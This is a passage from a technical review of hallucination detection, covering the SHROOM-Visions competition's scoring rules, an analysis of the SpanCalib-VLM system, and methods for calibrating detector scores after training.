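| Combined, validation | 0.413 | 0.391 |
| Combined, test | 0.321 | 0.255 |

The benefit of combining the two is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives the tagger's correlation as 0.406, which would shrink the gain from 0.044 to 0.007. Qwen's results also conflict with the rule. At a cutoff of 0.40 or lower, the combined system marks everything Qwen marks, so it can't leave more clean items unmarked than Qwen does. But it reportedly leaves a share of 0.913 unmarked, compared with 0.885 for Qwen alone. The results for the separate components may come from a different run.

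Abebe and Moslem call the correlation "calibration" throughout and conclude that calibration is strong overall at 0.413. The validation figure is a Pearson correlation, which measures how close two lists of numbers are to a linear relation. Like the rank correlation, it ignores the scale of the scores, so neither can test calibration. The average squared difference between final score and vote share would have been a suitable measure, and the training loss already includes that calculation for $\hat p$.

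### From validation to test

Most of the fall in IoU on the test set comes from a change in the mix of texts. The combined system's IoU was 0.913 on clean validation items and 0.196 on the rest. For these to average 0.391, about 27% of the items must have been clean. On the English test set, the organisers' baseline that marks nothing scored 0.155, which is the share of clean items there. With that share, the same performance on each kind of item would give an IoU of

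$$0.155 \times 0.913 + 0.845 \times 0.196 = 0.307.$$

The change of mix thus accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.14 drop. The mix changed partly because a third of the English test items are texts that people wrote with deliberate errors, while the training data, as Vázquez and colleagues explain, contain none.

The remaining drop has several likely causes. The human-written texts may be harder for detectors trained on model output. Abebe and Moslem also used the validation data to choose the training epoch and the weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which makes the validation results somewhat too favourable. The two correlations are not directly comparable, because the competition used Spearman's rank correlation instead of Pearson's. The best English entry on the test set had a correlation of 0.55 and an IoU of 0.48, so SpanCalib-VLM's graded training did not make it competitive with the leaders.

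### Removing the vote-share loss

To measure what each part contributes, Abebe and Moslem removed the parts one at a time.

| English validation | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.413 | 0.391 |
| Without the image model in the tagger | 0.413 | 0.388 |
| Without the vote-share loss | 0.318 | 0.330 |

The tagger performs almost as well without the image, so it must rely mainly on which kinds of phrases tend to be wrong. Those patterns may not hold in text from another source.

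Removing the vote-share loss lowers the correlation much more, by 0.095, and Abebe and Moslem conclude that direct training on vote shares is essential. The drop is probably too large to be chance, because the tagger's correlation varied by 0.04 between epochs of a single training run. The cause of the drop is harder to establish, because it depends on whether $P_c$ in the final score is $\hat p$ or $\hat y$.

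The paper doesn't specify which output $P_c$ is, describing it only as the tagger's token probabilities. But it also says that the combination uses "calibrated probabilities", and it credits the tagger's higher correlation to the output with the squared-error loss. Both remarks suggest that $P_c$ is $\hat p$. If so, removing the vote-share loss leaves $\hat p$ untrained, since no other term in the loss depends on it. Its small network would keep its random starting values and still supply 55% of the final score. Almost any training target, including a binary label, would work better than that, so the ablation would not be evidence for graded labels.

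If $P_c$ is $\hat y$ in both versions, the output for binary labels would be better because the tagger also learned vote shares, which would mean that the minority votes improved its internal representation of the text. $P_c$ may instead have been switched from $\hat p$ to $\hat y$ for the reduced version, and the comparison would then at least be between two trained outputs. The reported figures don't show which output was used. The reduced system's correlation of 0.318 is a little above Qwen's own 0.285, so the tagger's contribution may not have been pure noise, but Qwen's figure may come from a different run.

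A cleaner experiment would keep all three outputs and all three losses and replace the vote share $p$ in the squared-error term with the majority label. Both versions would then have a fully trained $\hat p$ and would differ only in whether that term uses the minority votes.

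## SHROOM-Visions: how cutoffs and clean items shape the score

SHROOM-Visions, the competition that SpanCalib-VLM entered, drew 27 teams and 623 submissions. Each item has an image, a question about it and an answer. A detector had to give the probability that each character of the answer belongs to a hallucination. It also had to assign each span one of five error types: invention (something that isn't in the image), mischaracterisation (something in the image, wrongly described), misread text, miscounting, and other. The languages were Chinese, English, French and Italian.

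### Answers about images, some with planted errors

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, called SHEEP. Five vision-language models wrote 18,400 of its 20,000 answers, and people wrote the other 1,600. The questions come from two collections designed to be awkward, with false premises or odd subjects such as three-legged cats, so errors are probably more common than in ordinary use.

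Half of the model answers are a random sample. To choose the other half, Mickus and colleagues used one of the five models, Gemma 3, to check all the answers for errors, then used the results to select a set with more of the rare error types. For the human-written answers, writers first produced 400 texts, 100 in each language, with planted errors of a single type. Translating these by machine into the other three languages, and correcting the translations by hand, brought the total to 1,600.

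Three annotators marked each answer, and a character's graded label is the share of them who marked it. Under the guidelines, claims that the image can't confirm count as hallucinations, but hedged statements ("it looks like") stay unmarked. One French answer says that a black sheep is grazing, that its head is bent down, and that this shows it is busy grazing on the green lawn. One annotator marked four phrases, another marked two longer passages, and the third marked all 168 characters. This gave 74 characters three votes, 53 two votes and 41 one vote. All three annotators found the answer wrong, so the labels vary only because they started and stopped their spans in different places.

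Agreement was highest on the human-written answers and lowest on the random sample, both on whether an answer contains an error and on the error's type and position. No single model's answers had higher agreement than the human-written ones, though Mickus and colleagues note that agreement varies about as much between models and between languages.

Part of the advantage comes from how they measured agreement on whether there is an error. With two possible verdicts, their measure is

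$$\alpha = 1 - 2D,$$

where $D$ is the share of pairs of annotators who disagree. Suppose annotators ignored the text and each marked something with probability $p$. Then $D = 2p(1-p)$ and $\alpha = (2p-1)^2$, which is 0 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.64 at $p = 0.9$. Agreement therefore looks better on texts where nearly everyone marks something, and the human-written texts were made to contain errors. This can't explain the higher agreement on error types among answers that all three annotators had marked. A deliberate error of one known type is probably easier to classify than whatever a model happens to get wrong.

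### One vote is enough

Vázquez and colleagues kept the rank correlation from 2025 and added a labelled version, which calculates a separate correlation for each error type that appears in the reference or the prediction, then averages them. A detector that finds the right words but names the wrong error type scores poorly on the labelled version. When *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* replaced a fixed error type with one chosen by a trained classifier, the labelled correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34, while the plain correlation rose only from 0.463 to 0.467.

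The change to IoU matters more for graded scores. In 2025, the reference contained the characters that more than half of the annotators had marked, and a team could submit its marks and its probabilities separately. In 2026, a single list of probabilities serves for all the metrics. With $v_c$ as the vote share of character $c$ and $s_c$ as the detector's score, IoU compares the sets

$$G = \{c : v_c > 0\}, \qquad P = \{c : s_c > 0\}.$$

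One vote is therefore enough to put a character in the reference. For the black sheep item, the reference is the whole answer, whereas a majority rule would select 127 characters. A detector that marked only the 74 characters all three annotators agreed on would have an IoU of 0.44, and one that marked the whole answer would have an IoU of 1. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, warns that variation in annotation boundaries can substantially affect span-level results. When annotators disagree about a boundary, the new rule uses the widest mark. Such disagreement is common in this data, where Ehsan and colleagues found that at least 80% of the hallucinated characters had only one vote.

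The change does remove an inconsistency in the 2025 rules, because for every metric a clean item is now a text that nobody marked.

The rule also penalises detectors for small nonzero scores, even when those scores accurately reflect their estimates. In the earlier ten-word answer, words four to seven had at least one vote. Detector A gave those words scores from 0.10 to 0.40 and every sound word 0.02, while detector B marked only words five to seven. The clipped version of detector A sets every score below 0.05 to 0.

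| Detector | IoU, 2025 rule | IoU, 2026 rule | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| A, clipped | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Mark everything | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |

Under the 2026 rule, detector A counts as marking all ten words, because 0.02 is above zero. Its IoU is the same as that of a detector that gives every word the same positive score. In a 200-word answer with four hallucinated words, even a detector that ranks the words perfectly would have an IoU of about 0.02 if all its scores were above zero. On clean items, an unclipped detector gets 0 on all three metrics, because it reports a hallucination where the annotators marked none. A team with graded scores therefore has to clip low scores to zero before submitting.

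The best place to clip follows from the definition of IoU. Suppose a character has probability $p$ of being in the reference. Marking it adds $p$ to the expected overlap and $1-p$ to the expected size of the union. In a long text with a current IoU of $J$, this raises the ratio if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > J, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{J}{1+J}.$$

At an IoU of 0.5, roughly what the best entries achieved, a character is worth marking if it has more than a one-in-three chance of getting at least one vote. With three independent annotators who each mark it with probability $q$, that chance is $1-(1-q)^3$, which exceeds one third when $q$ is above 0.13. A detector that correctly forecasts a vote share of 0.1 for a character should therefore submit 0 for it.

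Clipping worsens the Brier score only slightly. If 0.02 is the true frequency, replacing it with 0 adds 0.0004 per word. But clipping would badly mislead an editor who sums the probabilities to estimate the number of errors. A thousand words at 0.02 should contain about 20 hallucinated words, but the clipped probabilities would sum to 0.

The correlation gives teams little reason to give different scores to the characters they mark. Suppose annotators marked a fifth of the characters in a long text, four-fifths of them with one vote and the rest with two. A detector that finds exactly those characters and gives them all the same score has a correlation of 0.996. Graded scores can still help an imperfect detector by ranking its doubtful marks below its confident ones.

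### What marking nothing earns

One of the organisers' baselines marks nothing in any text, and its score on each test set equals the share of clean items in that set. Abebe and Moslem report its scores as 0.1549 in English, 0.1635 in Italian, 0.1679 in French and 0.2554 in Chinese, the same on all three metrics.

The match shows that the scoring program applied the stricter IoU rule from 2025, which awards 1 only if both the prediction and the reference are empty. Vázquez and colleagues instead write that items with "empty predictions or references get 1.0", but that would give the baseline a perfect score, because all its predictions are empty. *EgoAfford* (2026), a benchmark for outlining objects in images, uses the same rule as the scoring program for empty outlines. The overview also states that all systems beat the baseline, but the team WINNAR749 had practically the same scores as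 the baseline in every language, so its fine-tuned detector presumably marked nothing either.

Under this rule, the baseline's score on any part of the data is the share of clean items there. On the human-written answers, it ranges from 0.013 in English to 0.048 in Chinese, and 46 of the 1,600 answers are clean overall. Writers had deliberately put errors in these 46, but none of the three annotators marked anything in them. Translation may have removed a few of the errors. The rest remain in the text with a vote share of 0, so a detector that caught them would lose points.

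Clean items are much more common among the randomly sampled model answers, as the table of IoU scores shows.

| IoU | Human-written | Preselected by Gemma 3 | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, marking nothing | 0.013 | 0.162 | 0.296 |
| English, best entry | 0.565 | 0.464 | 0.444 |
| Chinese, marking nothing | 0.048 | 0.264 | 0.480 |
| Chinese, best entry | 0.575 | 0.487 | 0.579 |

The random sample is closest to how the models ordinarily answer these questions. On the Chinese part of that sample, the best entry beat an empty submission by only 0.10.

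The mix of clean items also distorts comparisons between languages. Vázquez and colleagues describe English as the most challenging language and report the highest scores in Chinese, but on the human-written answers, where almost nothing is clean, the best entries in the two languages were 0.01 apart. Abebe and Moslem attribute SpanCalib-VLM's high Chinese IoU on validation data to Chinese characters lining up well with tokens. If that were the main reason, Chinese should also score higher on human-written answers, but SpanCalib-VLM's IoU there was 0.156 in Chinese and 0.22 to 0.23 in the other three languages. On the random Chinese answers, its IoU was 0.540. More likely, the detector often marks nothing, which is often correct in Chinese.

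Vázquez and colleagues list a paper by Srinivas Harish (2026) on how rates of marking nothing affect the metrics. The published results allow a rough check of the proportion in its title, *Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing*. Clean items can contribute at most their share of the dataset to the mean IoU. That is at most 32% of the score for the leading English entry (IoU 0.487), 45% for the middle-ranked English entry (0.342), and 61% for a middle-ranked Chinese entry (about 0.42). SpanCalib-VLM's English validation results allow an exact split, because Abebe and Moslem report clean and hallucinated items separately. Clean items contributed about 0.25 of its 0.391, or 63%. "Half" is therefore about right for a middle-ranked entry and too high for the best English ones.

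Some of this credit is deserved. A reader needs a detector that stays quiet about sound text, and a perfect detector would earn the same points. The trouble is that a correct silence earns a full point, while finding a real error with imperfect boundaries earns perhaps 0.4. Suppose a text has probability $k$ of being clean, and the detector's marks would have an average IoU of $H$ if it isn't. Marking nothing earns $k$ on average, and marking earns $(1-k)H$, so silence pays when

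$$k > \frac{H}{1+H}.$$

The worse a detector is at locating errors, the more it gains from leaving texts unmarked. With $H = 0.4$, it should leave a text unmarked if the text has a 30% chance of being clean. SpanCalib-VLM had an IoU of 0.196 on hallucinated validation items, so it would gain by leaving a text unmarked whenever the text's chance of being clean exceeded 16%.

Entries left too many texts unmarked. On average, they marked nothing in 30.7 to 46.0% of items, depending on the language, which is about twice the share of clean items. Even if they recognised every clean text, they must have left at least 19% of the hallucinated English items and 27% of the Chinese ones unmarked. Several teams, including Sckwoky and L1cache, added a gate, a step that decides whether to treat a whole text as clean. The scoring rule is unlikely to be the only cause, since a weak detector would miss errors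 under any scoring rule.

The best cutoff depends on the share of clean items, so a team can't choose it for new text without knowing that share. Lowering SpanCalib-VLM's cutoff from 0.25 to 0.20 raised its IoU on hallucinated validation items from 0.196 to 0.217 but lowered it on clean ones from 0.913 to 0.854. These changes nearly cancelled out, and the overall IoU went from 0.391 to 0.390. With the smaller share of clean items in the English test set, lowering the cutoff would raise the overall IoU from 0.307 to 0.316.

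Other benchmarks score the two abilities separately. *EgoAfford* adds a second score only for items with something to find. *VIEScore2* (2026), which evaluates systems that locate defects in images, averages IoU over defective images only and separately counts the clean images with false alarms. Vázquez and colleagues suggest adding an explicit measure for clean items to future competitions. Users could weight separate scores by the share of clean text they expect, whereas the published SHROOM-Visions averages use the share of clean items in the test set.

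### First, or somewhere in the top ten

Vázquez and colleagues report the best results, averaged over the four languages, as 0.58 for correlation, 0.46 for labelled correlation and 0.51 for IoU. No single team reached the correlation or IoU figure, both of which match the averages of each language's best entry. Vroom-Vroom, which led the labelled ranking in three languages, averaged 0.57 on correlation, and TÜRKSAT, which led in English, averaged 0.50 on IoU.

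To see how much the rankings depended on the test items, the organisers resampled the test set 25,000 times and ranked the teams each time. TÜRKSAT's English entry had a labelled correlation of 0.433, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.57. Its average rank was 2.9, with an interval from first to tenth. In 45% of the resamples, the second-place team did better. Vázquez and colleagues conclude that small differences on the leaderboard are not evidence that one system is better than another.

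The intervals look much too wide, however. The baseline provides a check, because its score on each item is either 0 or 1. For 1,201 English items, the standard error of its mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.155 \times 0.845}{1201}} = 0.010,$$

so a 95% interval should run from about 0.13 to 0.18. The published interval for its correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.30, which is what a sample of about 28 items would give. For IoU, the published interval is 0.07 to 0.25, although the baseline has the same score on every item under both metrics. Resampling whole groups of related answers could widen the intervals, but it would widen both equally. Most likely, each resample contained far fewer items than the test set, and a different number for each metric.

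If so, the true intervals for the English correlations are about six times narrower, and TÜRKSAT's labelled correlation is uncertain by about 0.02 in either direction. The next two teams, at 0.425 and 0.417, would still be too close to TÜRKSAT to rank, but the tenth, at 0.324, would be clearly behind. A range from first to tenth therefore probably overstates the uncertainty.

The other source of instability is the kind of text in the test set, and more items would not remove it. Mickus and colleagues had argued that human-written errors can stand in for model errors when comparing detectors. The competition supports this for the preselected model answers, where team rankings correlated at 0.86 to 0.97 with those on human-written answers. For the random sample, the range was 0.58 to 0.91. Clean items are a likely reason for the difference, since detectors that often mark nothing score well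 on them. In English, L1cache ranked fifth by correlation on the random sample and 21st on the human-written answers. It had a gate for clean texts and did not use the image, and either could have hurt it on errors that people wrote while looking at the image.

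## Correcting scores after training

If a detector's scores rank words well but are on the wrong scale, developers can correct the scores without retraining the detector. They run it on labelled texts that weren't used in training, then fit a function that maps each score to how often words with that score were hallucinated. Researchers call this post-hoc calibration. The usual methods differ in how flexible the function is.

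### From raw score to observed frequency

Suppose a detector gives only three different scores to the 1,000 words set aside for calibration, and all three are too high. The last three columns show the scores after each correction.

| Raw score | Words | Hallucinated | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 5% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
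| 0.9 | 100 | 50% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Temperature scaling divides the log odds of every score by one number $T$:

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Scores move towards 0.5 when $T$ is above 1 and away from it when $T$ is below 1. Developers choose the $T$ with the lowest cross-entropy on the calibration data. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of multilingual models, does this by trying 60 values between 0.05 and 5 and then searching more finely around the best one.

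In the example, the best $T$ is 0.81. The scores of the 800 low-scoring words are too high, and temperature scaling can lower them only by pushing every score away from 0.5. The score of 0.9 therefore rises to 0.94, although half of the words with that score are sound. The ECE still falls from 0.20 to 0.17 because most words have low scores. No temperature can move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so this method suits scores that are too close to 0 or 1, or too close to 0.5, but not scores that are too high throughout.

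Platt scaling adds a shift:

$$s' = \sigma\big(a\operatorname{logit}(s) + b\big).$$

Here the best values are about $a = 0.82$ and $b = -1.79$, and the corrected scores are nearly right everywhere. The correction for class weights that Caplin and colleagues tested on chest X-rays is a special case, with $a = 1$ and $b$ equal to minus the logarithm of the weight. Fitting two numbers takes little data. *LProp* (2026), a study of uncertainty in question-answering agents, fits them on 103 to 123 examples. It requires $a$ to be positive, which preserves the order of the scores and so leaves AUROC unchanged. But Platt scaling assumes a particular S-shaped curve. If the hallucination rate rises to 0.5 and then stays there however high the score, no choice of $a$ and $b$ will fit.

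Isotonic regression assumes only that the hallucination rate never falls as the score rises. It starts from the observed rate at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower rate, it merges the two and assigns both their average rate, repeating this until the rates are in order. Three equally common scores with rates of 10%, 30% and 20% become 10%, 25% and 25%. Merging creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly. With few examples, the fitted rates reflect random variation in the data.

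Histogram binning divides the range of scores into intervals and replaces each score with the observed hallucination rate in its interval. It doesn't require higher scores to map to higher rates, so two neighbouring intervals can end up reversed by chance. It also erases differences within an interval. With ten equal intervals, a typical token detector puts nearly all words in the lowest one, where scores of 0.01 and 0.09 become the same number.

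Experiments on whole answers do not clearly favor either isotonic regression or Platt scaling. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) corrects the probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigns to its own answer being true, on three sets of mathematical questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.058, 0.057 and 0.045 after isotonic regression and 0.059, 0.087 and 0.039 after Platt scaling. The confidence intervals overlapped.

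Correcting scores can also make calibration worse. In one test in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the confidence a model stated in words from 0.355 to 0.044, but it raised the ECE of an already well-calibrated score from 0.030 to 0.124. Isotonic regression raised that second score's ECE to 0.138, while temperature scaling left it almost unchanged at 0.029. Fitting a correction on too few examples, or on examples unlike the test data, could cause this, so developers should check the original scores on separate data before replacing them.

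### One score, two frequencies

All four methods compute the corrected score from the original score alone, so spans with the same original score always get the same corrected score. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.3 to 100 dates and 100 names, and 50 of the dates and 10 of the names are hallucinated. The score matches the overall rate of 60 in 200, but it is too low for the dates and too high for the names, and none of the four methods can fix both errors.

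Abebe and Moslem's paper on SpanCalib-VLM makes a related objection: Abebe and Moslem write that temperature and Platt scaling miss uncertainty that varies from token to token. Multicalibration is one answer. It requires calibration within each of a list of groups, which may overlap:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid s = p,\; x \in g) = p \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

A simple version works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled words into cells, each with words from one group that have similar scores.
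2. Find the cell with the largest calibration error.
3. Add the difference between observed rate and mean score to every score in that cell.
4. Repeat until every error is below a chosen tolerance.

The repetition is necessary because groups overlap. A date in a German answer belongs to both "dates" and "German", and correcting one group can create a gap in the other. The process still ends because each correction lowers the Brier score on the calibration data, which can't fall below 0. Correcting a cell with a fraction $w$ of the words and a gap of $\delta$ lowers it by $w\delta^2$. In the example, the correction moves the scores for dates to 0.5 and for names to 0.1, and the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17.

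Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, applied this to whole answers. They had no natural list of groups, so they converted each question and answer into a vector representing its meaning, reduced the vectors to fewer dimensions, and sorted them into soft clusters, which let an answer belong partly to several groups. They then repeatedly corrected the group with the largest error until every group's error was below a threshold. They used 80% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing.

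The table gives Brier scores for trivia answers from Mistral-7B. About 69% of the answers were correct, so giving every answer that probability would score 0.214.

| Score for the answer | Brier, uncalibrated | Brier, multicalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability that the answer is true | 0.247 | 0.182 |
| Model's probability that the answer doesn't contradict itself | 0.644 | 0.213 |
| Agreement with ten other answers | 0.150 | 0.143 |
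| All scores combined | not reported | 0.111 |

The second row shows by far the largest improvement, but after multicalibration that score performs almost exactly as well as a constant prediction. It is no longer badly misleading, but it contains hardly any information. The first row is a more useful success, since that score went from worse than a constant to better than one. Combining the scores by logistic regression, which is Platt scaling with several inputs, gave the best result. On a fact-checking dataset, however, the correction made the best single method worse, raising its Brier score from 0.058 to 0.063.

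Valentin and colleagues conclude that calibration is critical, but they compare multicalibration only with no calibration, so ordinary Platt scaling might have achieved most of the gain. They also report no errors for separate groups. They describe the amount of labelled data needed as small, although 80% of the trivia set is more than 14,000 answers. They suggest that their methods could apply to phrases. A developer could then use languages, dates, names or kinds of error as groups, but multicalibration corrects only the groups the developer defines, and each would need enough labelled hallucinations.

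### Calibration without ranking

A low ECE is a poor reason to choose a detector, because post-hoc methods can change the scale of the scores but mostly not their order. The full HalluScan results for whole answers illustrate this. Cherif applied no post-hoc calibration apart from the reversals marked in the table.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Self-consistency | 0.638 | 0.372 |
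| Entailment by a separate model | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy (reversed) | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Language model as judge (reversed) | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval and verification (reversed) | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Self-consistency measures how much five sampled answers agree. Its ECE is more than four times that of semantic entropy, but it ranks answers better. Most of its scores are low, and answers with scores between 0.05 and 0.20 were hallucinated 39 to 69% of the time. Platt scaling could raise those scores without changing the AUROC of 0.638. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than guessing, and no order-preserving correction could raise it.

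The ECE of 0.083 is somewhat too favourable because Cherif chose the direction of each score after seeing how the methods performed on these answers. Reversing a score, from $s$ to $1-s$, affects its calibration, although Cherif states that it has no effect. If answers with a score of 0.1 are hallucinated 90% of the time, the error is 0.8 before the reversal and 0 after it.

The answers also came from three sources with very different hallucination rates: 93% on questions that invite common misconceptions, 74% on questions from a search engine, and 2.5% on multiple-choice school science questions. The combined rate is 56.5%, so a detector that always gave 0.565 would have an ECE of 0 on the combined data, but its score would be 0.54 too high on the school questions. A correction fitted on one of these sources would be similarly wrong on another, so a developer needs labelled text from the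 setting where the detector will run.

### When one word in fifty is hallucinated

A constant score can have a low ECE, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also warns. When errors are rare, a detector can also have a low ECE even if its most important scores are too high.

A skill score helps to expose this. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) uses it for generated programs. It compares a detector's Brier score with that of a constant equal to the overall rate:

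$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{constant}}}.$$

The next table uses a hypothetical example of 10,000 words, 200 of which are hallucinated. The last two detectors both flag one set of 200 words, 100 of which are hallucinated, and give each remaining word a score of 0.01.

| Detector | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every word | 0.020 | 0.0200 | −0.02 |
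| 0.02 for every word | 0 | 0.0196 | 0 |
| 0.9 for the flagged words | 0.008 | 0.0181 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 for the flagged words | 0.0002 | 0.0149 | 0.24 |

An ECE of 0.008 would look excellent in a paper, but half of the words scored 0.9 are sound. The error on those words is 0.4, and the ECE is low only because it also averages over the 9,800 other words. A separate calibration error for words scored above, say, 0.1 would reveal the problem.

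### A thousand tokens from 37 passages

Standard errors for calibration usually assume that observations are independent, but the tokens in a hallucinated phrase are not, because they are hallucinated together. *CORTEX* uses this dependence to smooth its scores. This dependence also means that a large number of tokens can provide little evidence about calibration.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports the number of hallucinated tokens in test sets of answers from two small models. The SmolLM2 answers contain 3,188 in 265 spans, about 12 per span, and the TinyLlama answers contain 18,995 in 707 spans, about 27 per span. A thousand hallucinated tokens from TinyLlama therefore amount to about 37 separate errors.

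Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector gives 0.7 to 1,000 tokens. If the tokens were independent, the observed rate would have a standard error of 0.014. If they come in 37 passages, each entirely hallucinated or entirely sound, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{37}} = 0.075.$$

An observed rate of 0.6 would be strong evidence of miscalibration in the first case and weak evidence in the second. ECE also counts gaps in either direction as errors, so chance alone would give this perfect detector an average gap of about 0.06 on these tokens.

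The remedy is to treat each text as one observation. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole students 1,000 times, because exam answers from the same student resemble each other. For hallucinated spans, a researcher could likewise resample whole texts, and also keep each text entirely in the calibration data or entirely in the test data. Otherwise the correction could be fitted to part of a span and tested on the rest.

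Long spans cause a different distortion, which more data would not remove. Suppose a detector gives 0.6 to ten 30-token passages, seven of them hallucinated, and to thirty two-token phrases, three of them hallucinated. Then 216 of the 360 tokens, or 60%, are hallucinated, so the detector is perfectly calibrated on tokens. But only ten of the forty items are hallucinated, while an editor relying on the score would expect 24. Whether the score is right therefore depends on whether the user is counting tokens or errors. Counting errors also requires dividing the text that isn't hallucinated into units, such as claims.

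### Calibrating to a majority

Every method so far needs an outcome to calibrate to, which in most datasets is the annotators' majority label. Baan and colleagues tested an ideal predictor that reproduces the human vote shares and found that it has a high ECE against that label. It could lower its ECE only if its probabilities were more certain than the vote shares.

Post-hoc calibration against majority labels would push scores to false certainty on words where annotators disagree. Suppose three annotators label every word, and a detector's score for each word equals the share of annotators who marked it as hallucinated. The majority label is 1 for words marked by two or three annotators and 0 for the rest. Isotonic regression fitted to these labels would turn 0.33 into 0 and 0.67 into 1. The ECE against the majority labels would fall to 0, but the detector would no longer distinguish a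 word that one person marked from a word that nobody marked.

Temperature scaling had a similar but milder effect on RoBERTa. It reduced the number of items on which the classifier was very far from the human votes, but also the number on which it was almost exactly right.

To see how good a classifier could realistically be, Baan and colleagues built two reference predictors, each from 20 of the 100 votes on every item. The two had almost the same distribution of errors, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.004. The divergence between a reference predictor's error distribution and RoBERTa's was 0.688 before scaling and 0.611 after. The test slightly favors the reference predictors, because the 100 votes used to judge them include their own 20, but that can't explain such a large difference.

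The case against majority labels assumes that annotators really disagree. Baan and colleagues used items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, and strict quality control makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. With hallucinations, annotators also disagree because some miss errors or are unsure where an error starts and ends. Estimating the probability that a date is false therefore requires calibrating to dates checked against good sources, because neither the vote share nor the majority label measures that probability.

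When the goal is to predict annotators' votes, the problem is the majority label rather than the grouping of words by score. If each annotator's mark counts as a separate outcome, a perfect predictor has an ECE of 0. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can use vote shares instead of binary labels, even with three annotators, because chance differences average out over many words. Baan and colleagues still prefer to measure the error on each item, because errors within a group can cancel, as they did for the dates and names above.

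The shortage of annotators becomes a problem again when error is measured on single words. If half of all annotators would mark a word, the sampling variance of the vote share keeps the expected squared error at or above 0.083 with three annotators and 0.021 with twelve.

Researchers can estimate the floor and subtract it. For a word with vote share $v$ among $n$ independent annotators, an unbiased estimate of the sampling variance is

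$$\frac{v(1-v)}{n-1}.$$

The share of annotators who mark a word as hallucinated varies with who happens to label it, and the variance of that share can be estimated from the votes. With three annotators, the estimate is 0.11 for a word with one or two votes and 0 for a word with none or three. Subtracting the average of these estimates from the detector's Brier score against the vote shares gives an estimate of the detector's own squared error. For example, if each annotator is equally likely to mark or not mark each word, the variance is about 0.083, so a detector with a Brier score of 0.100 has a squared error of only about 0.017. The estimate for a single word is very noisy, so the subtraction is useful only for averages over many words.

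### The few measurements on tokens and spans

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 measure the calibration of hallucination scores on single tokens or spans, and fewer test a correction. SpanUQ has a low ECE, but it is measured against how often a model contradicts itself. Park and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they report calibration errors before and after temperature scaling on HalLoc, the dataset of image descriptions with inserted errors.

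Their error for hallucinated tokens is in effect one minus the average score, and their error for sound tokens is the average score. The table gives the averages from the detector that reads only the text and the image, for false objects in captions and false relationships in single sentences.

| Average score | Objects, before | Objects, after | Relationships, before | Relationships, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
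| Hallucinated tokens | 0.784 | 0.830 | 0.911 | 0.977 |
| Sound tokens | 0.0014 | 0.0045 | 0.063 | 0.042 |

For relationships, scores clearly improved: the average rose on false tokens and fell on sound ones. For objects, the average rose on both. About 1% of caption tokens belong to false objects, so the average score over all tokens rose from about 0.9%, slightly too low, to about 1.3%, which is too high by a larger margin. Park and colleagues' averaged error improved from 10.9% to 8.7%, but ordinary calibration may have become worse.

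Temperature scaling helped much more with the probabilities that InternVL, a vision-language model, assigned to its own words. On captions, it reduced the same error measure from 55.7% to 24.1%, still well above the trained detector's error before any correction.

More evidence exists for claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tests scores on biographies written by five models. A score based on whether other responses imply a claim had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15 and Brier scores of 0.18 to 0.19. A model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.09 to 0.23 for claims but 0.28 to 0.48 for whole sentences. One likely reason is that a sentence can contain several claims, so confidence that suits one claim may be too high for all of them together. A correction fitted on one size of unit may therefore not work on another.

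Outside hallucination detection, *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration* (2025) applies temperature scaling to spans that a detector labels as machine-written. Each span's score includes the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. If that sum has a positive weight, longer spans get lower scores even when each token is equally likely to be machine-written. Using one temperature for all spans can't correct for length, but Platt scaling with length as a second input could.

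### Abstaining on misquoted scripture

Some uses need only a guarantee that errors will be rare among the cases a system accepts. This is easier to provide than a correct probability for every case. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin) takes this approach to quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadiths, the reported sayings of the Prophet Muhammad.

The data come from a 2025 competition described in *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025). Six language models answered religious questions with supporting quotations, and experts in Islamic studies marked each quotation as correct or incorrect. In the part that Rushdi and colleagues used, a system receives a misquotation and must supply the true text or state that none exists. Competitors had to answer every case.

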